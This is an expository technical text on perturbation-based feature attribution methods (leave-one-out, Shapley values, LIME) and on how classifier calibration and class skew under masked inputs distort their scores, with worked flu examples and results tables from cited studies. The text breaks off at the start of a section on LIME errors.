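# Perturbation-based feature attribution and classifier calibration under masked inputs

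## How masking features yields attribution scores, and what calibration means

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by scoring how much each feature of the input (a word, a patch of an image, a column in a table) contributed to it. If a classifier reads a patient's record and returns a 90% probability of flu, an attribution might credit most of that figure to the patient's fever and a little to the cough. Perturbation-based methods compute these scores by masking some features, running the classifier on the rest, and recording how much the output changes. SHAP and LIME are the best known. These methods only query the classifier and don't need access to its internals, so they work on both decision forests and neural networks.

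A classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives each patient in a large group a 90% probability of flu, about 90% of them have flu. People usually check calibration on ordinary inputs, but perturbation-based methods compute every score from probabilities on masked inputs, which can look quite unlike the training data.

### Masked predictions

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 explanation methods that work by removing features. Three choices define each method: how to remove a feature, which model behaviour to track, and how to summarise the results for a reader.

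Some notation makes this precise. Let $x$ be an input with $d$ features and let $D$ be the set of all of them. Pick a kept set $S$, the features to leave alone. The masking function $\pi(x, S)$ returns a copy of $x$ in which the features in $S$ have their own values and every other feature has a stand-in, such as zero. The masked prediction is the classifier's output on that copy:

$$f_S(x) = f(\pi(x, S)).$$

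This notation comes from Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*. The masking level is the fraction of masked features, $(d - |S|)/d$. At level 0 the masked prediction is the ordinary prediction $f_D(x)$, and at level 1 it is $f_\emptyset(x)$, the output when every feature is masked. Some methods draw replacement values at random and average the outputs over many draws; for these methods, $f_S(x)$ is that average.

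A multi-class classifier returns a probability for each class, and most attribution methods explain one class at a time. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) calls such methods class-dependent, meaning that the attribution scores for "flu" and "cold" can differ on the same patient. In the formulas below, $f_S(x)$ is the probability of one chosen class. Some implementations instead explain the logits, the raw class scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities.

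For example, a classifier might read two features, fever and cough, and return a probability of flu. For one patient it returns 0.9 on the full record, 0.8 when only fever is kept, 0.6 when only cough is kept, and 0.5 when both are masked. How much did each symptom contribute?

### From masked predictions to scores

Leave-one-out ablation is the simplest answer. Mask one feature, keep all the others, and take the drop:

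$$\phi_i = f_D(x) - f_{D \setminus \{i\}}(x).$$

Fever scores 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and cough scores 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. The method needs only $d + 1$ queries, but it fails when features are redundant. If two features carry the same evidence, masking just one doesn't change the classifier's output, so both score zero even if the classifier relies heavily on the pair.

Shapley values deal with redundancy by looking at every kept set. They come from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on them. The score of feature $i$ is

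$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(f_{S \cup \{i\}}(x) - f_S(x)\bigr).$$

The bracket holds the change in output when feature $i$ joins the kept set $S$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains the weights by starting from a fully masked input and restoring the features one at a time in random order. The weight on $S$ is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$, so the Shapley value is the average change in output when $i$ is restored.

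Two features can be unmasked in two orders, each with probability one half. Unmasking fever first raises the output from 0.5 to 0.8, and unmasking it after cough raises the output from 0.6 to 0.9. Fever's score is therefore ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.3. Cough's score is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.1. The two scores sum to 0.4, the difference between the fully masked output (0.5) and the ordinary output (0.9).

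Shapley values are the only scores that always satisfy four conditions: they add up to $f_D(x) - f_\emptyset(x)$; two features with identical effects get identical scores; a feature that never changes the output gets zero; and the scores are linear in the masked predictions. Lundberg and Lee proved a similar uniqueness theorem for explanations that are sums over features. Much of SHAP's appeal rests on these theorems. They justify how SHAP averages the masked predictions $f_S(x)$, but they don't establish that those predictions are sensible.

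For every size from 0 to $d - 1$, the weights on all kept sets of that size sum to $1/d$. Heavily masked inputs therefore make up a large share of the calculation. If an explainer cuts an image into 100 patches, for example, comparisons with 5 other patches visible count for as much in total as comparisons with 95 visible.

Exact computation needs all $2^d$ masked predictions, about a million for 20 features, so in practice software samples.

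LIME takes a different route. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed to approximate the classifier near one input with a linear model that a person can read. The procedure draws a random number of features to keep, picks that many at random, masks the rest and queries the classifier, and it repeats this many times (5,000 in one of their timing examples). It then fits an intercept $\beta_0$ and one coefficient per feature by weighted least squares:

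$$\min_{\beta} \sum_{S} w(S)\Bigl(f_S(x) - \beta_0 - \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i\Bigr)^2.$$

The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the score of feature $i$. The weight $w(S)$ is smaller for masked inputs farther from the original. Ribeiro and colleagues use $\exp(-\text{distance}^2/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. In the flu example, the fit is exact for any positive weights, with an intercept of 0.5 and scores that are again 0.3 and 0.1.

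LIME and Shapley values are closer relatives than they look. Lundberg and Lee found a weighting,

$$w(S) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d - |S|)},$$

under which the LIME regression returns exact Shapley values, and they called the resulting method Kernel SHAP. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full kept set, which forces the linear model to match the classifier at both ends. With ten features, a kept set of size one gets 70 times the weight of a kept set of size five.

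All three methods share a structure. Stack the masked predictions for every kept set into one long vector $v$. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, showed that the scores are then

$$\phi = A v,$$

where $A$ is a matrix with one row per feature and one column per kept set. The attribution is a linear summary of the masked predictions. For the flu example, the rows of $A$ are short enough to print:

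| Method | Feature | None kept (0.5) | Fever kept (0.8) | Cough kept (0.6) | Both kept (0.9) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Fever | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Leave-one-out | Cough | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Shapley | Fever | −½ | ½ | −½ | ½ | 0.3 |
| Shapley | Cough | −½ | −½ | ½ | ½ | 0.1 |

For LIME, Lin and colleagues give the matrix in closed form. Let $Z$ list the kept sets as rows of zeros and ones, with an extra column of ones for the intercept, and let $W$ hold the weights on its diagonal. The coefficients are $(Z^\top W Z)^{-1} Z^\top W v$, and dropping the intercept leaves the scores. This derivation covers plain or ridge-penalised least squares, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues first choose a few features with the Lasso, a penalised regression that sets many coefficients to zero. That choice depends on the masked predictions, so the original version of LIME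 is linear only once the selected features are fixed.

The methods give the same scores in the flu example because fever adds 0.3 there whether or not the cough is present. When features interact, the methods give different scores. Sarpong and Commey use the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With zero replacing each masked feature, the full input gives 1 and the three masked inputs give 0. Leave-one-out then gives each feature a score of 1, so the scores add up to twice the output. Shapley values give each feature ½. LIME's scores depend on its weights. With a weight of 1 on the full input, ½ on each input that keeps one feature and ¼ on the empty one, each feature gets ⅔. All three calculations are correct, but each method's matrix $A$ encodes a different notion of contribution.

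So far the scores explain one prediction, which makes them local explanations. A global explanation describes the classifier's behaviour over a whole dataset, and Ribeiro and colleagues caution that the two can diverge: a feature can matter across the data and hardly at all for the case at hand. To get global scores, one replaces the masked prediction with a measure of average performance. Decker and colleagues define the predictive power of a kept set as the fall in average loss when the classifier gets the features in $S$ instead of a fully masked input:

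$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl(L(f_\emptyset(X), Y)\bigr) - \mathbb{E}\bigl(L(f_S(X), Y)\bigr).$$

Here $Y$ is the true label, $f_S(X)$ is the full list of class probabilities, and the loss $L$ is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the true class. A Shapley average of $v(S)$ then divides the classifier's performance among its features.

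### Stand-ins for a missing feature

Most classifiers are functions of $d$ inputs and can't be evaluated with any of them missing. The masking function therefore has to substitute some value for each masked feature, so for them $f_S(x)$ is not strictly the output "without" those features, as everything above assumes.

Images are usually masked with black or grey patches. Ribeiro and colleagues grey out super-pixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. Other methods blur the region or use a generative model to fill it with plausible content. For text, an explainer replaces the word with a special token or a placeholder string, or sets its count to zero if the classifier works on word counts. For tables, it can insert the column's mean, a value from a random row, or a value sampled to be consistent with the features it has kept. The medical experiments in *Missingness Bias Calibration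 in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) use typical replacements: black patches for scans, the string UNKWORDS for text and the column mean for tables.

The classifier processes whatever replaces a masked feature as ordinary input. Some brain scans already contain black patches, so it can treat a patch added by masking as part of the scan. Replacing a patient's age with the column mean describes a middle-aged patient, which gives the classifier possibly wrong information about age when masking was meant to remove that information. Deleting a word gives a different sentence. Taking replacement values from random rows avoids relying on a single value but can produce impossible combinations, such as a pregnancy in a man's record. Drawing values that fit the kept features avoids such combinations but requires estimating how every subset of features depends on every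 other.

Some replacement values still reveal information about the values they are meant to hide. Covert and colleagues require that a masked prediction not depend on the masked values, and they point out two popular techniques that violate this requirement. Blurring removes fine detail but leaves large smooth shapes, such as mountains, recognisable. LIME for tabular data replaces a category with a different one, so the replacement still depends on the original value.

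Training can bring masking closer to actually removing features. One option is to train a separate classifier on each subset of features, but the explanation then describes those classifiers instead of the original. Jethani and colleagues train a single additional model on randomly masked inputs, using a mask value outside each feature's normal range. The model learns to treat that value as "missing", which a classifier without this training has not learned to do.

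The choice of stand-in changes the scores even when the classifier works well. Take the product $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) again, but use (1, 0) as the reference point instead of (0, 0). Masking $x_1$ now does nothing, since its stand-in equals its value, and the Shapley scores change from ½ and ½ to 0 and 1. Sarpong and Commey regard both results as valid answers to different comparison questions. Calibration addresses a further problem, which is that masked inputs often fall far from the training data and distort the classifier's probabilities.

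### Calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate calibration with the standard example that about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. They also showed that the neural networks of the time were often poorly calibrated. A 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than a small network of an older design, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

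Suppose a flu classifier returns a probability of 0.8 for each of 100 patients and 0.3 for each of another 100. In the 0.3 group, 30 patients have flu, so that output is calibrated. In the 0.8 group, only 60 have flu, so that output is too high. Expected calibration error, a common summary of calibration, is computed by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. The gaps here are 0.2 and 0, so the error is 0.1.

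Guo and colleagues define calibration for the top class alone. That is too weak for attribution, since a user may ask for an explanation of any class. A three-class model might return 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for a group whose true frequencies are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Its top class is perfectly calibrated and its other two probabilities are the wrong way round. Decker and colleagues therefore use the full condition, $P(Y \mid f(X)) = f(X)$: among all inputs that receive the same list of probabilities, the labels occur with exactly those frequencies. They measure departures from it with the KL calibration error,

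$$\mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{KL}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl(D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y \mid f(X)) \,\|\, f(X)\bigr)\Bigr), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as they separate. For the patients at 0.8 it equals 0.6 log(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.2), or about 0.105 with natural logarithms. The other group contributes zero, so the error over all 200 patients is about 0.052. The divergence penalizes overconfidence near certainty much more than the plain gap does. An output of 0.99 where the true frequency is 0.8 gives a divergence of about 0.43, four times as large for a gap of nearly the same size. The error of masked predictions is the same quantity with $f_S$ in place of $f$.

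Calibration is a property of predictions on a group of inputs. A single patient either has flu or does not, and neither outcome shows that 0.8 was the wrong prediction, so no calibration test can tell whether the classifier was off for one particular patient. A classifier can also be calibrated on a group and uninformative about every patient in it. This happens if it returns 0.5 for 100 patients, 50 of whom have unmistakable flu and 50 of whom are plainly healthy. In the attribution example, the classifier predicts 0.8 when only the fever is kept. That prediction is calibrated if 80% of all records with the cough masked that receive 0.8 belong to patients with flu. Each choice of features to keep defines a different population of masked inputs, and a classifier can be calibrated on full records but badly miscalibrated on some of these populations.

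An extreme case shows how little calibration demands. Let 30% of all patients have flu, and let a model return 0.3 for everyone. All patients fall into one group, 30% of that group have flu, and the KL calibration error is exactly zero. The model is also useless. It cannot tell any patient from any other, and since masking never changes its output, every leave-one-out, Shapley and LIME score is zero. The expected cross-entropy loss separates the two qualities:

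$$\mathbb{E}(L) = H(Y) - I(f(X), Y) + \mathrm{CE}_{\mathrm{KL}}(f).$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of the labels, the uncertainty about them before seeing an input, and the mutual information $I(f(X), Y)$ is the part of that uncertainty that the model's output removes. Decker and colleagues prove a version of this decomposition for masked predictions. The constant model's calibration error, the last term, is zero, but its output carries no information about the labels, so its loss stays at $H(Y)$, about 0.61 here. Masked predictions can therefore have a low calibration error even when they carry no information about the labels.

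The usual repair for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides all logits $z_k$ by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$f(x; T)_k = \frac{\exp(z_k / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}.$$

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace temperature scaling to a 1958 test of binary forecasts by the statistician David Cox. Guo and colleagues made it popular for neural networks. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities towards equality, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. Because $T$ is positive, scaling doesn't change the order of the classes, so the accuracy stays the same. One fits $T$ by minimising the cross-entropy on a fresh set of labelled examples, which is easy because $T$ is the only parameter. If the classifier gets every example in that set right, the best temperature is zero, which makes every prediction completely certain. This is a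 risk when the set is small.

On the 200 flu patients the best temperature is about 2.1. Because the same temperature applies to every output, it lowers the output of 0.8 to 0.66, nearer the true 0.6, but also raises the correct 0.3 to 0.40. The KL calibration error falls from 0.052 to 0.015. Temperature scaling cannot correct some errors. In a two-class problem, for example, an output of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever the temperature, even if only 30% of those cases belong to the class. Matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds a constant to each, can correct this kind of error. It can also change which class gets the highest probability, and Mattei and Loureiro proved that temperature scaling is the only such linear map that never does.

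## What classifiers predict when features are masked

Masking features can lower a classifier's accuracy, distort its confidence and shift its predictions towards particular classes. These effects often occur together, but each can occur alone, and most experiments have measured only one or two.

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because masking removes information. A well-calibrated classifier would become less confident as its accuracy fell. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% but average confidence stays at 90%, the classifier is overconfident on masked inputs.

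Skew concerns the mix of predictions over a whole dataset. Sridhar and colleagues measure it by counting how often each class comes out on top, before and after masking, and taking a Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$\text{missingness bias} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q_{\text{masked}} \,\|\, q_{\text{clean}}\bigr).$$

Here $q$ lists the share of inputs that the classifier assigns to each class. If it predicts flu for 30 of 100 full records but for only 10 of the same 100 after masking, the bias is about 0.12.

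This measure ignores the true labels and the probabilities, so it can disagree with calibration. Suppose 30% of patients have flu and the classifier predicts flu for 30% of the full records. If it returns a flu probability of 0.3 for every patient when all features are masked, it is perfectly calibrated, but the top class is now "healthy" for everyone and the bias is 0.36. If masking instead turns every probability of 0.6 into 0.99 and every 0.4 into 0.01, the classifier becomes far more confident with less information, but the bias is zero because no top class has changed.

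### Confident predictions from a few words or pixels

Early evidence of misplaced confidence came from text. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the words that mattered least to a model's confidence, as long as its answer stayed the same. The tasks were answering questions about a paragraph, answering questions about an image, and deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. They shortened only the question or the hypothesis, and searched over several orders of deletion to find the shortest inputs that preserved the answer.

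The shortened inputs averaged 2.3 words for questions about paragraphs, 1.5 for hypotheses and 2.3 for questions about images. The model's confidence fell slightly on the first two tasks and rose on the third. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model gave the same correct answer and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Another question asked where the Broncos, an American football team, practised for the Super Bowl. The paragraph named both teams' practice grounds, so nobody could tell which answer was right without the word "Broncos", but the model's confidence hardly changed when it was removed. With the shortened inputs, crowd workers' score on the paragraph questions fell from 81 to 32 out of 100, and their accuracy on the image questions fell from 76% to 41%.

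The search accepted a deletion only if the model's answer stayed the same, so the models were exactly as accurate on the shortened inputs as on the full ones, and these results don't show miscalibration in the strict sense. Attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP choose which features to keep without regard to the answer. The experiment therefore shows that a model can be highly confident on an input with almost no evidence, but not that such inputs are common among those LIME or SHAP would use. The models were also small recurrent networks, each built for one task, and quite unlike current language models.

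A fragment may also carry more evidence than people notice. The hypotheses in the premise-and-hypothesis dataset contain wording patterns that let a model predict the label without the premise. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 of the shortened hypotheses to a network with a different architecture, it made the same prediction 81% of the time. This agreement suggests that the fragments reflect patterns in the data as well as quirks of one network.

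Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, examined this possibility for image classifiers. They used CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. For each image, a search masked the pixels that contributed least to the predicted class until 5% of the pixels remained on CIFAR-10, or 10% on ImageNet. As a control, they kept pixels at random. They tested ordinary classifiers on both kinds of masked image and then trained new classifiers on them.

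| Classifier and data | Full images | Selected pixels | Random pixels | Random pixels, after training on such inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 (5% kept) | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 50.3% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 (5% kept) | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 53.7% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet (10% kept) | 77.2% | 73.9% | 0.8% | 64.5% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet (10% kept) | 76.1% | 45.1% | 0.3% | 55.7% |

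On CIFAR-10, the classifiers were slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the full images, by 0.01 to 0.04 on average. Human participants classified only 19% of these images correctly, compared with 10% expected from guessing. New classifiers trained on the selected pixels were about as accurate as classifiers trained on full images, and Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels contain real statistical signals. This evidence is not conclusive, because the search depends on the class that the original network predicted, and the positions of the surviving pixels may reveal that class. The signals also differ between networks. One ResNet18 classified the selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but a second copy trained from a different random start reached only 25.8% on the same pixels.

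The random pixels are more relevant to attribution, because LIME and Shapley sampling also keep features at random. On these inputs the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers did no better than guessing. Inception v3's accuracy fell from 77% to below 1%, but the same architecture reached 65% after training on such inputs. Most of the loss, about 64 of the 76 percentage points, therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the input rather than from missing information. Scattered single pixels are a harsh test, though, because most explainers mask whole patches, which leaves the texture inside the other patches intact.

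### Skew towards particular classes

A classifier that fails on masked inputs might spread its errors evenly over the classes or concentrate them on a few. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) compared two ImageNet classifiers of similar size and found strong concentration in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but little in ViT-S, a vision transformer. ResNet-50 slides small filters across the image and needs a complete grid of pixels, so the researchers removed patches by blacking them out. ViT-S cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each into a list of numbers that includes its position, and processes these lists as a set of any size, so the researchers could drop patches without replacing them.

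When a random half of the patches were black, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The transformer's predictions stayed spread almost evenly over the thousand classes, as they should, because ImageNet's classes are about equally common. A photograph covered in black squares looks a bit like a crossword puzzle, and the ResNet seems to have classified the mask instead of the photograph.

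The ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first, which are mostly background, so lost information can't explain the change. Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones, as measured by distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. When the transformer's prediction changed, it usually moved to a related class. In a separate test, removing the people from 21,634 photographs disrupted the ResNet's labels for the other objects more than the transformer's.

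The skew was similar whether the masked features were replaced with black, an average colour, a random colour or random noise. Blurring reduced the skew, but it also hides less information. The skew was weaker for very large patches. It also appeared in ResNet-18, Inception v3 and VGG-16.

This comparison changes both the architecture and the way of removing a patch. To separate the two, Jain and colleagues also blacked out patches for the transformer. It still did much better than the ResNet, and dropping the patches improved it further. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the transformer itself, and switching from black patches to dropped ones should help less than the original comparison suggests. Training also matters, since a ResNet trained with half of its patches black changed its predictions far less often under masking.

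Masking can also bias transformers' predictions. Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned a larger vision transformer, ViT-B16, to detect brain tumours in MRI scans. Black patches shifted its predictions towards "healthy" even when the tumour remained visible, and the shift persisted when the masks avoided the central patches, where tumours are most likely.

Even classifiers with built-in support for missing values can make skewed predictions. One example is XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. On two medical tables, leaving masked values blank skewed its predictions more than filling them with the usual column means. This is probably because trees trained on complete records have no examples from which to learn which branch a blank should follow.

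The same study covers a current language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on two sets of medical exam questions with some words masked. Even after fine-tuning on masked questions, the model had a missingness bias of 0.17 on one set and 0.15 on the other. Both values are higher than the bias in the flu example above, where two thirds of the flu predictions disappeared.

Other recent work on language models uses masked confidence for different purposes. *DMDIntel* (2026) ranks the words of a prompt by importance, replaces the top-ranked ones with whitespace, and treats a larger drop in accuracy and confidence as a sign of a better ranking. Any distortion in the confidence after masking would affect this comparison. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) masks varying amounts of a vision-language model's written reasoning, from none to all, and records the confidence the model then states. This masks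 the model's own output rather than input features, but the technique could also be used on features. It blocks the model's attention to the chosen words instead of deleting them, so the other words keep their positions. It is the closest equivalent in text to dropping an image patch.

### Calibration error under masking

Decker and colleagues used the KL calibration error to measure directly whether the predicted probabilities are right, which can't be determined from changed predictions or skewed class counts. For tables, they tested a plain neural network (an MLP) and a residual network on four datasets, replacing masked features with column means. For images, they tested four ImageNet classifiers, replacing masked features with either zeros or blur. The classifiers were two convolutional networks (ResNet50 and DenseNet121), a vision transformer, and SigLIP, a vision-language model that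 classifies an image by matching it to text descriptions of the classes.

This error is hard to estimate because two inputs rarely receive exactly the same list of probabilities, so an estimator has to pool inputs with similar outputs. Decker and colleagues used an estimator that converges to the true error as the sample grows, with at least 5,000 fresh examples per measurement. On ImageNet that is about five images per class, so the image results are probably not precise to all the decimal places reported.

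The table gives the average and maximum error across masking levels. The last two columns show the same errors after ordinary temperature scaling, with one temperature fitted on unmasked data.

| Data and stand-in | Classifier | Average | Maximum | Average, clean-data temperature | Maximum, clean-data temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, mean | MLP | 0.042 | 0.153 | 0.045 | 0.166 |
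| Covertype, mean | MLP | 0.041 | 0.080 | 0.056 | 0.112 |
| Credit, mean | MLP | 0.213 | 0.476 | 0.264 | 0.596 |
| Pol, mean | MLP | 0.174 | 0.674 | 0.169 | 0.652 |
| Electricity, mean | Residual network | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| Covertype, mean | Residual network | 0.044 | 0.096 | 0.061 | 0.141 |
| Credit, mean | Residual network | 0.072 | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.085 |
| Pol, mean | Residual network | 0.285 | 0.863 | 0.319 | 1.017 |
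| ImageNet, zeros | ResNet50 | 0.224 | 0.418 | 0.060 | 0.181 |
| ImageNet, zeros | DenseNet121 | 0.163 | 0.377 | 0.097 | 0.264 |
| ImageNet, zeros | ViT | 0.094 | 0.262 | 0.117 | 0.306 |
| ImageNet, zeros | SigLIP | 0.072 | 0.201 | 0.045 | 0.148 |
| ImageNet, blur | ResNet50 | 0.247 | 0.416 | 0.062 | 0.166 |
| ImageNet, blur | DenseNet121 | 0.035 | 0.071 | 0.011 | 0.026 |
| ImageNet, blur | ViT | 0.014 | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.056 |
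| ImageNet, blur | SigLIP | 0.026 | 0.055 | 0.010 | 0.025 |

Before any correction, the maximum calibration error ranges from 0.012 to 0.863 on tabular data and from 0.037 to 0.418 on images. For comparison, a classifier that outputs 0.99 when the true frequency is 0.8 has an error of 0.43. Some classifiers are therefore badly miscalibrated under masking, but others, such as the residual network on the electricity data, are close to calibrated.

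Filling masked regions with blur instead of zeros greatly reduces the maximum error for three of the four image classifiers, to about a fifth of its size for DenseNet121, a seventh for the ViT and a quarter for SigLIP. Part of this improvement may again come from hiding less of the image.

The ViT's result with zeros also qualifies the transformers' good results in the skew experiments. A model's probabilities can be wrong even when it seems robust because its prediction stays the same while much of the image disappears. The two studies used different transformers, and Decker and colleagues painted over patches instead of dropping them, so their figure is not evidence against dropping.

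Calibration error usually grows as more features are masked. It did so for both types of network across ten tabular datasets. An earlier paper, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), reports the same tendency for DenseNet, ViT and SigLIP when masked features are replaced with zeros.

ResNet50 is the exception because its calibration error was largest at low masking levels. Its maximum error is also almost the same whether masked features are replaced with zeros (0.418) or blur (0.416), as expected if the peak occurs where masking has barely altered the image. ResNet50 was probably already miscalibrated on ordinary images, so its maximum is weak evidence about the effect of masking. DenseNet121 illustrates that effect better because its maximum changes so much with the replacement.

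In their theory, Decker and colleagues define the maximum over all kept sets $S$, but in their measurements they take it over masking levels. Each level pools many different kept sets, so errors within a level can cancel.

In the flu example, keeping only fever and keeping only cough are both at masking level ½. Suppose the classifier returns 0.7 for both, for equal numbers of patients, and the true frequency of flu is 0.9 among those with only fever kept and 0.5 among those with only cough kept. The pooled frequency is 0.7, so the measured error is zero, even though the errors for the separate kept sets are 0.12 and 0.09. Pooling can hide error but never add any, because the Kullback-Leibler divergence is convex. So, apart from estimation noise, the maxima in the table are lower bounds on the true maximum over kept sets. Nobody could measure that maximum directly on images, because there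 are about $10^{29}$ ways to keep half of 100 patches.

### Why calibration on clean data need not carry over

Temperature scaling fitted on clean data does not reliably improve calibration under masking. It raised the maximum error in seven of the eight tabular settings. Among the image classifiers, it raised the maximum error for the ViT (from 0.262 to 0.306 when masking with zeros and from 0.037 to 0.056 when masking with blur) and lowered it for the other three.

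Both outcomes are possible because masking changes which inputs receive a given output. The patients who receive 0.8 on their full records are a different group from those who receive 0.8 with the cough masked, and flu need not be equally common in both groups.

Suppose 90% of the patients who get 0.8 on full records have flu. The classifier is underconfident there, and a temperature of about 0.63 corrects this by moving 0.8 up to 0.9. Suppose also that when the cough is masked, only 60% of the patients who get 0.8 have flu. The classifier is overconfident on these records, but the same temperature still moves 0.8 up to 0.9. The KL calibration error falls from 0.04 to zero on the full records but rises from 0.10 to 0.31 on the masked records.

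If the classifier is overconfident on both clean and masked inputs, the temperature fitted on clean data helps on both but may be too weak for the masked ones. This would fit DenseNet121 with zeros, whose maximum fell from 0.377 to 0.264 but remained high. ReCalX, which uses a separate temperature for each range of masking levels, lowered the maximum in all 16 settings.

Feng and colleagues argued in 2018 that temperature scaling matches confidence to accuracy over the whole input distribution, so it does nothing specific about overconfidence on shortened inputs. Carter and colleagues later tested this on CIFAR-10. A temperature fitted on clean data cut ResNet20's expected calibration error from 3.9% to 0.9%, but the average share of pixels sufficient for 99% confidence rose only from 2.4% to 2.9%. For VGG16 the share rose from 2.2% to 8.3%, but the 8.3% average covers only 23 images, because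 after scaling almost no test images reached 99% confidence even with every pixel in place.

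## How errors on masked inputs carry into Shapley and LIME scores

Leave-one-out, Shapley and LIME scores are weighted sums of masked predictions, so any error in those predictions enters the scores with the same weights. Let $f^*_S(x)$ be the masked prediction of a corrected classifier, and let $\varepsilon_S = f_S(x) - f^*_S(x)$ be the error of the actual one. The algebra below holds for any standard of correctness. Because $\phi = Av$, the scores are off by

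$$\phi - \phi^* = A\varepsilon.$$

Sridhar and colleagues argue that if a model's predictions on masked inputs are wrong, nobody can trust the scores to reflect its reasoning. But according to the formula, errors of the same size can either reverse a ranking or leave it intact, depending on their pattern.

### Bounded errors

The error in a Shapley score is

$$\phi_i - \phi_i^* = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(\varepsilon_{S \cup \{i\}} - \varepsilon_S\bigr).$$

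The weights are positive and sum to 1. If no masked prediction is off by more than $e$, each bracket lies between $-2e$ and $2e$, and so does their weighted average. A Shapley score is therefore off by at most $2e$. The error reaches this limit if the classifier overshoots by $e$ whenever feature $i$ is present and undershoots by $e$ whenever it is masked. Leave-one-out scores have the same limit because each is the difference between two predictions.

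Many users care more about the ranking than about the exact scores. The gap between two Shapley scores depends only on kept sets that contain one of the two features without the other:

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\bigl(f_{S \cup \{i\}}(x) - f_{S \cup \{j\}}(x)\bigr).$$

These weights also sum to 1, so the gap is off by at most $2e$. Two features are in the right order if their computed gap is larger than that. In the flu example, the gap between fever and cough is 0.2, the difference between the fever-only prediction (0.8) and the cough-only prediction (0.6). Errors below 0.1 cannot reverse the order of the two symptoms. If the fever-only prediction were 0.1 too high and the cough-only prediction 0.1 too low, both corrected predictions would be 0.7 and the symptoms would tie.

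Errors on the full input and on the fully masked input do not affect the gap between two features' scores. They change only the total divided among the features, $f_D(x) - f_\emptyset(x)$.

### Errors that depend only on the masking level

Suppose the error is the same for every kept set of a given size, and write $e(k)$ for the error when $k$ features are kept. Each size carries a total weight of $1/d$ in the Shapley formula, so every feature's score shifts by

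$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\bigl(e(k+1) - e(k)\bigr) = \frac{e(d) - e(0)}{d}.$$

The errors $e(1)$ to $e(d-1)$ cancel because each appears in the sum once with a plus and once with a minus. If the errors on the full and fully masked inputs are zero, the Shapley scores are therefore exactly right, however large the errors on partly masked inputs. With ten features, a correct prediction on the full input and a prediction that is 0.2 too high on the fully masked input, every score is 0.02 too low and the ranking doesn't change.

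Leave-one-out scores all shift by $e(d) - e(d-1)$, so their ranking doesn't change either. But if masking any one of ten features lowers the classifier's output by 0.05 more than it should, each score is 0.05 too high and their sum is 0.5 too high.

Real errors are unlikely to be this uniform. A probability of 0.02 cannot fall by 0.1, so a classifier that shifts towards "healthy" on masked inputs will lower some flu probabilities much more than others.

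### LIME

For LIME the error in the coefficients is

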